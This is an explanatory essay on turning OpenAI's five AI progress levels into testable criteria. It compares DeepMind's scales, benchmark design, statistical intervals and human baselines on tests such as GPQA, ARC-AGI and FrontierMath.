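# How to tell whether an AI system is a reasoner, an agent, an innovator or the equal of an organisation

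## Where do these categories come from, and what exactly do they say?

In July 2024, OpenAI told its staff that it would track progress in AI by five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Roughly, a chatbot holds a conversation, a reasoner solves problems as well as a person, an agent acts on someone's behalf, and an innovator invents things or helps to invent them. At the last stage, AI does the work of a whole organisation.

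OpenAI described each stage in a short phrase but gave no test for it. To judge whether a system is an agent, for example, an evaluator has to decide which tasks to use, under what conditions, whom to compare the system with, and what level of performance is sufficient. The phrases give less guidance than they appear to, partly because more than one version is in circulation.

OpenAI presented the scale at an all-hands meeting on Tuesday 9 July 2024. The public learned of it two days later from Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024), which relies mainly on an OpenAI spokesperson. Executives and other senior leaders had put the levels together and considered them a work in progress. They planned to show them to investors and others outside the company, gather feedback from employees, investors and the board, and perhaps adjust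 the levels over time. *The 5 steps OpenAI thinks will lead to AI building and running* (Griffin, 2024) reprints two sentences about the scale that OpenAI posted on X on 23 July. In them, OpenAI again calls the levels a work in progress and promises to "share more soon."

Eight months earlier, researchers at OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind had published their own scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues, 2023). AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely a machine that can do most of what human minds can do. The researchers hoped the scale would provide a common language for comparing systems, as the levels of autonomous driving do. Its grades are "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman", and they rate how well a system performs. OpenAI's categories name kinds of work instead, and Goldman (2024),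 in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that DeepMind's list doesn't include the work of an organisation.

### Two wordings for each level

The short wording appeared in an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. Axios copied out the wording for each level in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*. The longer wording comes from the body of the Bloomberg story.

| Level | Short document, from Axios | Bloomberg's account |
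|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | Converses with people in ordinary language, as the AI of 2024 already did |
| 2. Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Does basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Spends several days taking actions on a user's behalf |
| 4. Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Comes up with new innovations |
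| 5. Organisations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same |

Only the short wording is certainly OpenAI's own. The reporters didn't put their longer descriptions in quotation marks, so "several days" may be the company's phrase or a journalist's summary.

The difference in wording matters little for chatbots, but it does matter for reasoners. "Human-level" could mean the level of an average adult, a good student or the best specialist alive. Bloomberg's account specifies someone with a doctorate, but makes the test easier by limiting the tasks to "basic" ones and taking away the person's tools. It doesn't give the subject of the doctorate or say whether the machine must also work without a calculator or a search engine. A system could pass on one wording and fail on the other, for instance by beating most adults at everyday puzzles while losing to physicists at physics.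 PYMNTS's retelling, *OpenAI Defines Five Steps From AI to AGI*, keeps the doctorate but drops both "basic" and the person's lack of tools, which makes the test considerably harder.

The short wording and Bloomberg's account differ most on agents. Software that spends about a minute booking a restaurant table has taken an action, so it meets the short wording. Bloomberg's account requires several days, which could mean either elapsed time or the amount of work a person would do in that time. A fast system might finish a person's week of work in an hour, while a system that mostly waits for email replies could run for a week and do very little.

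Descriptions of innovators differ on whether the AI has to do the inventing itself. A system that "aids in invention" may only be helping somebody else invent, while a system that comes up with innovations does it itself. Within days, Quartz had described AI that can help develop new inventions, and The Decoder had described AI that can make them. If helping is enough, the category arguably had members before anyone announced it. Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School whom Griffin quotes, thought that innovators were in some ways already here in 2024, since people were using chatbots to generate ideas, write code and create art. If the system must do the inventing, somebody has to show that the idea was new and that it came from the machine, which is far more work.

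The two wordings for organisations match, and neither specifies the organisation's size, its line of business, or how many people may remain on the staff. Both a three-person bakery and a ministry of defence would qualify as organisations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* added its own condition, that the AI must run the whole organisation "without human input".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another version that November in an interview with the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator (*How To Build The Future*, 2024). His agents carry out longer-term tasks on their own, perhaps interacting with their surroundings many times, and ask people for help when they need it. His innovator is "like a scientist" and explores a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period to work out what is going on. He called the top level "slightly amorphous" and described it as the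 same thing at the scale of a whole company. His descriptions of agents and innovators are much closer to Bloomberg's account than to the short document, which is decent evidence that OpenAI meant the stricter reading all along. But Altman did not specify a number of days, and an agent that may stop and ask for help is easier to build than one that may not.

### Where OpenAI has placed its own models

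At the July 2024 meeting, executives told employees that the company was on the first level and close to reaching the second. They also demonstrated a research project using GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model. According to an unnamed person cited by Bloomberg, OpenAI thought the project showed some new skills that amounted to human-like reasoning.

Two months later the company released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* describes an investor event that September where Altman tied o1 to the reasoner level and said he expected agents to follow quickly. At OpenAI's developer conference in early October, he said "we clearly got to level two with O1". The commentary video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024) includes the clip. In the Y Combinator interview he softened this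 to "we think we got there".

In the clip, he supported the claim only by saying that o1 could do "really quite impressive cognitive tasks" and was a very smart model. He didn't compare it with any group of people, with or without doctorates. The video's narrator, who is sympathetic to the claim, argued that it had become easier to find a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails than the reverse. That criterion is sensible, but it is the narrator's own, and it compares o1 with an educated adult, whereas Bloomberg's account refers to a person with a doctorate. The narrator also mentions SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research on which an early release of o1 scored 7.7%, but sets the result aside as more relevant to level four than to level two. Someone who took the doctorate seriously could just as well count it against level two, and OpenAI has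 published nothing that would settle the matter.

Altman explained on the same occasion why OpenAI had created the levels. The company used to ask whether each finished system was AGI, and could easily answer no. By 2024 that answer had become harder to give, and the term "AGI" had become "so overloaded" that the company was trying to stop using it as a general label and use the levels instead. Goldman had already noticed that AGI, which OpenAI exists to build, is not on the list, and that readers could not tell whether it was supposed to arrive at level four, level five or a hypothetical level six.

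OpenAI does not seem to have officially placed any system at the three highest levels. When it launched Operator, a system that works a web browser for its user, in January 2025, the presenters called it "our first agent" and defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently", according to the transcript in GoTranscript's *AI Operator Launch* (2025). They used the same word as the scale but apparently did not claim that Operator had reached that level. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* describes a demonstration in which Operator shopped for groceries, looked for concert tickets and booked a table. These tasks all involve taking action, but none of them takes several days.

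In the Y Combinator interview, the host suggested that a project from a recent o1 programming contest sounded like an innovator, which is level four. Altman replied that he had expected the step from agents to innovators to need some sizeable new ideas, but that this demonstration and a few others had convinced him that creative use of existing models could already produce a great deal of innovation. He did not say that level four had been reached.

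Since then OpenAI has mostly used other measures. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Altman spoke of an intern-level research assistant, to be followed by a fully automated AI researcher. These are jobs, and they have no fixed place on the five-level scale. The five "principles" he published in April 2026 are commitments such as democratisation and resilience, although The Independent's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI* (2026) presented them as steps towards human-level AI. *The future of the firm*, an essay by Asirvatham and Mokski on OpenAI's website about AI inside companies, is closer to the subject of level five. Asirvatham and Mokski work at OpenAI but state that the views are theirs and not the company's.

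The overloaded term AGI has also come back into use. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the press report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, seems right to read this as a claim about history rather than a finding that Astra had passed a test for AGI.

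Despite the promise to share more soon, no later official definition of the levels is known as of early October 2026, nor is any official test for them. *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, a research paper from July 2026, still cites the levels as an "internal classification" that Bloomberg reported.

### What a measurement has to keep apart

Altman's sentence about o1 places a model on the scale. A model is the trained network alone, which takes in text or images and produces text or some other output. People nearly always use a system, meaning the model together with the software around it. That software, called the harness, gives the model tools, a memory and repeated turns, so that it can try something, look at the result and try again. The distinction matters when judging the contest project that sounded like level four. A start-up called Camfer connected o1 to computer-aided design software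 it had already built, and let the combination revise an aerofoil repeatedly until a shape that would not have flown became one that produced a competitive amount of lift. If that was innovation, it was the work of the combination, and o1 might have made no progress without the design software.

The same case illustrates elicitation, which is the effort people put into prompts, tools and computing time to get a model's best performance. Little elicitation gives low scores, which an outsider cannot easily distinguish from those of a weak model. A good result shows that a system can do the task, but a bad one shows only that it failed under that particular set-up.

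Researchers use the word "capability" for what a system can do under good conditions. Capability differs from tendency, which is what the system usually does. A model may be able to work through a long task but habitually stop halfway to ask whether it should go on. Both differ from permission, which is what the owner allows the system to do unsupervised, such as spending money or sending messages. The narrator of the video about o1 wanted something like 99.99% accuracy before trusting an o1 agent with a credit card, but withholding the card would not change the agent's abilities.

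The DeepMind scheme grades autonomy separately from performance, whereas OpenAI's phrase for agents combines the two. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the autonomy levels, from lowest to highest, as a tool under full human control, a consultant that waits for a request, a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that takes the lead while people guide it, and a fully autonomous agent. An owner could run the same model at several of these levels on the same afternoon. Axios wrote in 2024 that neither company's levels referred to autonomy, but it was mistaken about DeepMind's.

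Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A raw score means little until people have been given the same tasks. The measured performance of a described group of people is called the human baseline, and it can be surprisingly low. On one well-known set of graduate-level science questions, people at doctoral level average around 60%, according to the narrator of the o1 video, so a machine that answers two thirds of the questions correctly does better than they do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that has developed its own indicators of AI capability, argues for anchoring scales in human abilities because these stay relatively fixed, whereas AI progress can quickly overtake a scale without such an anchor. Its review of language tests found that the level a given test corresponds to can change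 when the test's makers make the tasks harder. A human anchor keeps a scale steady only if it specifies which people it refers to, and the phrase "human-level problem-solving" doesn't specify them.

The levels were meant to replace the term AGI, but it is still in use. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of jobs, as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines it by intellect instead, as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can, and reports scores from a framework that covers ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. These scores average uneven results, which were strong in reading, writing, mathematics and general knowledge and poor in speed and long-term memory storage. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a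 later Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) complain that people often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system. Two people may therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define it differently.

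## What does it take to turn a category name into a test?

To decide whether a system belongs in a category, an evaluator needs an operational criterion, a version of the definition that states the tasks, the conditions, the comparison group and the pass mark. For example, an evaluator could narrow OpenAI's short wording for agents, "systems that can take actions", to the single job of arranging business travel for a company's employees.

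### The parts of an operational criterion

The evaluator starts with a population of tasks, meaning every task that the claim covers. Here it could be all the trips that staff request in a year, including difficult ones that involve visas or cancelled flights. Running them all is impractical, so the evaluator tests a sample. A random sample supports a claim about the whole year's requests, while three trips that the system's maker picked for a demonstration support a claim only about those three.

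Benchmarks rarely choose their tasks at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, nearly all published between 2020 and 2024. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and at least 27% relied partly on whatever data was easy to get. Using convenient data can bias a result in ways that are hard to see. For example, the AIME, a school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

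The next choice is the comparison group. Professional travel agents would set a higher standard than employees who book their own trips twice a year, and a system could easily do better than the employees but worse than the agents. Bean and colleagues found a human baseline in only 32.4% of the benchmarks, so most of them provide no measurement of what "human-level" means.

The conditions cover tools, time, money and the number of attempts. If the travel agent may telephone a hotel and the system may not, the result mostly reflects access to a telephone. The number of attempts matters more than people often expect. A system that succeeds 30% of the time has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. It's reasonable to report the higher figure when someone can easily pick out the good attempt, as with a computer program that either passes its checks or doesn't.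 The higher figure is less appropriate for booking travel, where five attempts might mean buying five non-refundable tickets.

The pass mark sets the score a system must reach, but not how reliably it must perform each task. A system could score 80% by always succeeding on the same four fifths of the trips and always failing on the rest, or by having an 80% chance of success on every trip. A company could use the first system by giving the difficult trips to a person, but with the second, nobody would know in advance which trips would go wrong. The evaluator can tell the two apart only by running each task several times.

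Finally, someone has to check the results. The most common method in the review is to compare the answer with a stored key, which 81.3% of the benchmarks do at least partly. This works for a sum but not for an itinerary, where many different answers are acceptable. The alternatives are human raters, who are expensive, and a second language model acting as judge, which also makes errors. The checker should have no stake in the result, which is a reason not to leave the job to the company that built the system.

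### What Levels of AGI settles and what it leaves open

Google DeepMind's 2023 scale is the fullest published attempt to organise these choices. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and extracted six principles that they think any good definition should follow.

A category's definition should concern what a system can do and ignore how it does it, which excludes questions about consciousness or human-like thought. It should require both breadth and quality, because a system that attempts everything but is often wrong hasn't achieved much. It should cover cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask for help, while treating physical work as optional. It should depend on a system's potential, so that a law against deploying the system would not change its level. The tasks should have ecological validity,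 meaning they resemble things people value in real life, even where these are harder to score. The definition should also set out several levels instead of a single threshold.

The resulting scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. The table lists the performance bands and shows where Morris and colleagues placed systems in September 2023. They have since renamed the fourth band from "virtuoso" to "exceptional".

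| Band | Required performance | Narrow systems (2023) | General systems (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
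| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. From the second band upwards, that group contains only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are fluent and literate in it. This is a much better specification than "human-level", but it leaves open who counts as skilled. For drafting a contract, the skilled adults could be everyone who writes competently or only practising lawyers, and a system might rate as expert against one group and below competent against the other.

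To earn a general rating at a given level, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 were already "competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" at most other tasks, so their overall rating was "emerging".

Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark. They didn't specify which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks", and they hesitated to set the share that a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. They did describe how the evidence should work. An evaluator can show fairly easily that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. To show that it has reached the level, the system must pass most of a broad benchmark, and that result stays provisional because testers keep adding new tasks to the benchmark.

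The upper bands would also be hard to measure. A random sample of 100 skilled adults has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%, and an evaluator would need about 300 people to reduce that chance to 5%. No sample could establish that a system beats all humans, and most kinds of work, unlike chess, have no world champion to test it against.

Judging a system's potential can conflict with insisting on realistic tasks. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But they add that it may be only competent in practice, since most users don't know how to write prompts that produce its best work. The level depends on who writes the prompts, so a usable criterion has to specify whether that person is a specialist or an ordinary customer.

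Better performance "unlocks" a higher level on the separate autonomy scale, which means that the level becomes workable but nobody has to use it. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become workable only with exceptional or superhuman general systems, partly because such an agent must know when to consult a person. In the travel test, the evaluator should record how much help each run received, because a system that books 90% of trips with an employee approving every step has not shown that it could book 90% alone.

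### The cognitive framework of 2026

In March 2026 Google DeepMind returned to the problem of the missing tests with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which divides general intelligence into ten faculties taken from research on human minds. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and suppressing a wrong impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

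To evaluate a system, the evaluators run it on many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to people, and work out what percentage of the people it beats. Each task should isolate one faculty, and the tasks should vary in format because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. The evaluators should keep the tasks private so that no system has been trained on them. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results.

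The human baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the system. Comparing a system with this group can give a very different result from comparing it with the skilled adults of 2023. A system that beats 95% of high-school graduates on a chemistry problem could still do worse than the median chemist. This baseline also wouldn't show whether a system is a reasoner in Bloomberg's sense, which refers to someone with a doctorate.

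The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall level. A system below the human median on even one faculty probably struggles with some real tasks that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten does at least as well as half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten does at least as well as nearly everyone on each. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring the system to equal the best score in the sample, but that score depends on a single person and its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

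Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing whole systems, including the harness, because companies often don't disclose what is inside a product, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone wouldn't predict how the product behaves with its tools. The drawback is that a tool can replace the ability under test. If the task is to recall historical events and the system can search the web, the score measures its ability to search. They compare this to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. They suggest deciding which tools to allow for each test and giving human participants the same ones. Testing whole systems seems right for agents and organisations, where most of the work involves using tools. It's less obviously right for reasoners, since a test might be meant to measure what the system can do without tools.

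The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. When Google DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the framework's ten faculties, those with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Creativity is not among the ten. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure it objectively, since people disagree about whether a novel product is any good. So the framework can help identify innovators only indirectly, through related abilities such as flexible thinking. Burnell and colleagues also say that tests of faculties can't replace trying a system on the work it will do.

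### Exact thresholds and where they come from

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) sets numerical thresholds. It adapts the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can extract. Its levels run from fixed office automation at level 0 to "full AGI" at level 4, with superintelligence beyond. The scale scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, planning, memory, coordination and economic output, and the paper's main table sets 27 minimum scores for levels 2 to 4. Planning, for example, must reach 0.5 for level 2, 0.7 for level 3 and 0.9 for level 4.

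Each axis score is calculated from a raw result and two anchors. The lower anchor L is what a decent baseline system achieves, and the upper anchor U is a target such as the performance of an expert team. The score is (raw result − L) / (U − L), cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose a system's raw planning result is 60 and L is 20. If U is 80, the system scores 0.67 and misses the 0.7 that level 3 requires. If U is 70, the same raw result gives a score of 0.8, and the system passes. The 0.7 threshold therefore has no fixed meaning until somebody chooses the anchors, and Chojecki leaves that choice to whoever runs the evaluation.

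Another problem with the autonomy axis is that its formula counts how many actions a system takes without interruption, up to a cap, whether or not they achieve anything. A fixed script can therefore score higher than a language-model agent. In Chojecki's illustrative simulation, which uses invented numbers, the script scores 0.98 for autonomy and the agent scores 0.64.

Chojecki combines the axes with a geometric mean, so a zero on any axis should make the whole index zero. Yet in the same simulation the language-model agent scores 0.00 for revising itself and still gets an index of 0.40. Rounding can't explain a gap that large. Someone would presumably have caught it in a trial on real systems, but Chojecki calls the work theoretical, tests no actual agents and releases no tasks.

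Very little so far justifies the numbers. Chojecki calls them defaults that particular fields may tighten, and suggests human performance as an anchor for some axes but gives no data for it. An evaluator could defend a pass mark by showing that competent people reach it, or by working out how many failures the user can tolerate. Suppose a travel department loses $50 on a bad booking and spends $20 of staff time on every trip it arranges by hand. The system would save the department money as long as fewer than two bookings in five were bad. A hospital's threshold would be very different.

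Still, his approach has merits. He wants evaluators to publish their thresholds before the test so that nobody can change them after seeing the score. Two of his requirements would also be useful whatever the thresholds were. One is that a system keeps most of its performance (80% by default) for a week while websites and software libraries change around it and nobody repairs it. The other is that when a system finds a new tool and improves, the gain should disappear once the evaluator takes the tool away, which is decent evidence that the tool caused the improvement.

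### What twenty tasks can show

Suppose the travel evaluator has settled everything above, set the pass mark at 80%, and drawn 20 trips at random. The system arranges 16 of them properly, which is exactly 80%. But the claim is about all the trips, and a different 20 would probably have given a different score.

The Wilson interval, a standard method for pass-or-fail results, gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed score. It includes every rate p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where one standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n and n is the number of tasks. If the true rate were 58%, 1.96 standard errors would be about 22 percentage points, just enough to reach the observed score of 80%. The highest rate that fits is about 92%, so the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The system may fail on as many as two trips in five or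 as few as one in twelve, so the evaluator cannot tell whether its true success rate is above or below the threshold.

With 20 tasks and an 80% line, the whole interval lies above the line only if the system passes all 20, and below it only if the system passes 12 or fewer. Scores from 13 to 19 are inconclusive. The interval narrows slowly as tasks are added. A system that scores 90% needs about 62 tasks for its whole interval to lie above the line, and one that scores 85% needs about 250. If a system's true rate is exactly 80%, the result will usually be inconclusive however many tasks it attempts. The criterion should therefore state in advance whether a system passes when its score reaches the line or only when the whole interval lies above it. The second rule seems wiser for an agent that can spend a company's money.

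Many evaluators use a simpler textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and works well for large samples. For 16 out of 20 it gives about 62% to 98%, and the upper end is too high. For 20 out of 20 it gives an interval of zero width, which implies certainty that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the formula's 95% intervals consistently contain the true value less than 95% of the time, while the Wilson interval's rate is usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for small pass-or-fail tests.

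All this assumes that the tasks are independent draws. If 15 of the 20 trips use the same airline's website, one confusing button could determine most of the score. Running each trip five times produces 100 results but still covers only 20 trips. If the pass mark comes from human performance, it is also uncertain, because the evaluator measured only some people. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the published benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

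### Whether the test measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe traits such as personality directly, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl with formalising it. A test can give very precise scores and still measure something else. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can also produce the same score every time and still cover too little of the ability in question.

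Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics word problems, as a worked example. The paper that introduced GSM8K presents it as a test of informal reasoning. To solve a problem, a model must understand the text, find the right steps and do the arithmetic, so a model that reasoned correctly could still get the answer wrong by multiplying incorrectly. To reduce such errors, the GSM8K paper used a calculator with its model. Bean and colleagues would go further and remove arithmetic from the test by scoring a mathematical expression instead of a final number. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

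Across the whole sample, 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. These figures are rough because they leave out most tests that companies produce outside academic conferences, and because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. But the gaps in definitions and evidence are too wide for that to matter much.

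Researchers can check a benchmark's validity by comparing it with other benchmarks. Two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly, and a test of reasoning should agree less closely with a test of knowledge. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed about as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability. The bias label looked wrong for accuracy scores on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, because those scores followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than they followed other tests of bias.

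This result means that a high rank on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of strength in reasoning specifically, but it doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the large ones may be better at nearly everything. If so, even perfect tests of separate abilities would rank the models in much the same order. Desai and colleagues used only tasks with a single question and answer, so their result doesn't carry over directly to agent tests, which run over many steps.

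Contamination also damages validity. It occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, appear in the model's training data, so the model can answer from memory. Bean and colleagues think it likely even when developers act in good faith, because public tests spread across the web. A milder form can occur without a leak, when researchers keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular benchmark and so gradually fit their models to it. When other researchers wrote a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on the new problems than on the originals.

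The obvious remedy is to keep test questions private, as both Bean and colleagues and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommend. But outsiders then can't check whether a question is ambiguous, badly marked or irrelevant to the ability being tested. Giving an auditor access to the questions solves most of this problem, provided the auditor doesn't work for the company whose system is being tested.

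## When does a system solve problems at human level?

The phrase "human-level problem-solving" and Bloomberg's description of a person with a doctorate and no tools do not fully specify which people, problems or working conditions a test of reasoners should use. Several well-known reasoning tests come with measured human results. On most of them, whether a system was above or below human level has at some point depended on whose results were used for comparison.

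### Which people

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that searching the web wouldn't give the answers away. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors they later recognised. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

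"A person with a doctorate" could mean a score of 65% or 34% on GPQA, because a physicist is an expert on the physics questions but an outsider on the chemistry ones. The difference mattered when GPQA came out, because GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of 198 of the questions. That was slightly above the outsiders and far below the experts. Leading models passed 90% during 2025, and since then it has hardly mattered whether the criterion means an expert or an outsider.

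Diamond's human baseline is also hard to interpret. The set includes only questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders did not. Those specialists therefore have a perfect score by construction, which doesn't measure how well new specialists would do. The 65% comes from the full set, so anyone who compares it with a model's Diamond score is comparing results on different sets of questions. New specialists would probably score somewhat higher than 65% on Diamond, since the selection removed questions that the original specialists got wrong.

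The ARC-AGI tests require much less education. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, runs the series. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

The foundation's leaderboard lists humans at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that these figures measure different things. The 98% is the score of one person who attempted all the private tasks (a second person scored 97%). Online workers in an independent study averaged 64% on a public set of evaluation tasks. The 100% means that at least two people, out of the nine or ten who typically tried each task, solved it at least in part; it is not any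 one person's score. From the number of people who solved each task, the post estimates that the average tester got about 53% or less on the tasks used to score AI systems. Another post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, gives an average of 60%.

By the first post's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 already scored higher than the average tester when the leaderboard still showed it almost 50 points below the listed human score. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which is far above any estimate of the average person's score but still below the listed human score. A panel score is a reasonable test of whether people can solve these tasks, but it's a poor standard for a reasoner because it combines the successes of different people and ignores their failures.

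The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the goal, and how to reach it. The foundation again describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which the foundation deliberately made easier. All ten people who tried one of these games finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The listed results add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

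Some of those failures may reflect effort more than ability. Testers let people play each game for up to about 20 minutes, but the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes. People received at least $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game they solved, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game and trying another. When a model scores badly, evaluators worry that the test failed to bring out its full ability, and the same worry applies to people.

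### Which problems

Test makers usually keep or drop problems based on who can solve them, and this can build the gap between people and machines into the test. For example, ARC-AGI-3 includes only games that some people finished, and GPQA Diamond includes only questions that its specialists answered correctly.

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. Specialists in many subjects submitted questions, and the organisers kept those that leading models of the time got wrong. The exam has 2,500 questions, including one on the anatomy of hummingbirds and one on translating an inscription from a Roman tombstone. The best models scored under 10% at launch, but the way the questions were selected made low scores nearly certain. In November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for its Gemini 3 Pro model without tools and 45.8% when the model could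 search the web and run code. The organisers didn't test a group of people on the whole exam, and it's hard to see which group they could have used, since almost anyone would fail most questions outside their own subject. Without a human score for comparison, the exam can track progress between models but can't show when one has reached human level.

FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, has a similar problem at its hardest levels. It consists of unpublished mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. The first three tiers range from advanced undergraduate to research level, and the best models solved under 2% of the problems when the test came out in November 2024. Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025, contains only research-level problems.

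Epoch did try to measure how well people do on the lower tiers. *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* (2025) describes a contest in which about 40 mathematicians and strong students, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model of that year, solved 22%. Its score was above the team average but below the combined result, much as GPT-5.2's later was on ARC-AGI-2. The time limit also put the people at a disadvantage, because many FrontierMath problems take a specialist hours or days.

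AI scores on Tier 4 are now close to perfect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98%. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), puts the score at 97.6% and reports that Astra then solved the one problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The best score at launch was about 5%, but the problems have changed since then. There were 50 at launch and there are now 43, after an update that, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the earlier failures may have been correct answers to badly written questions.

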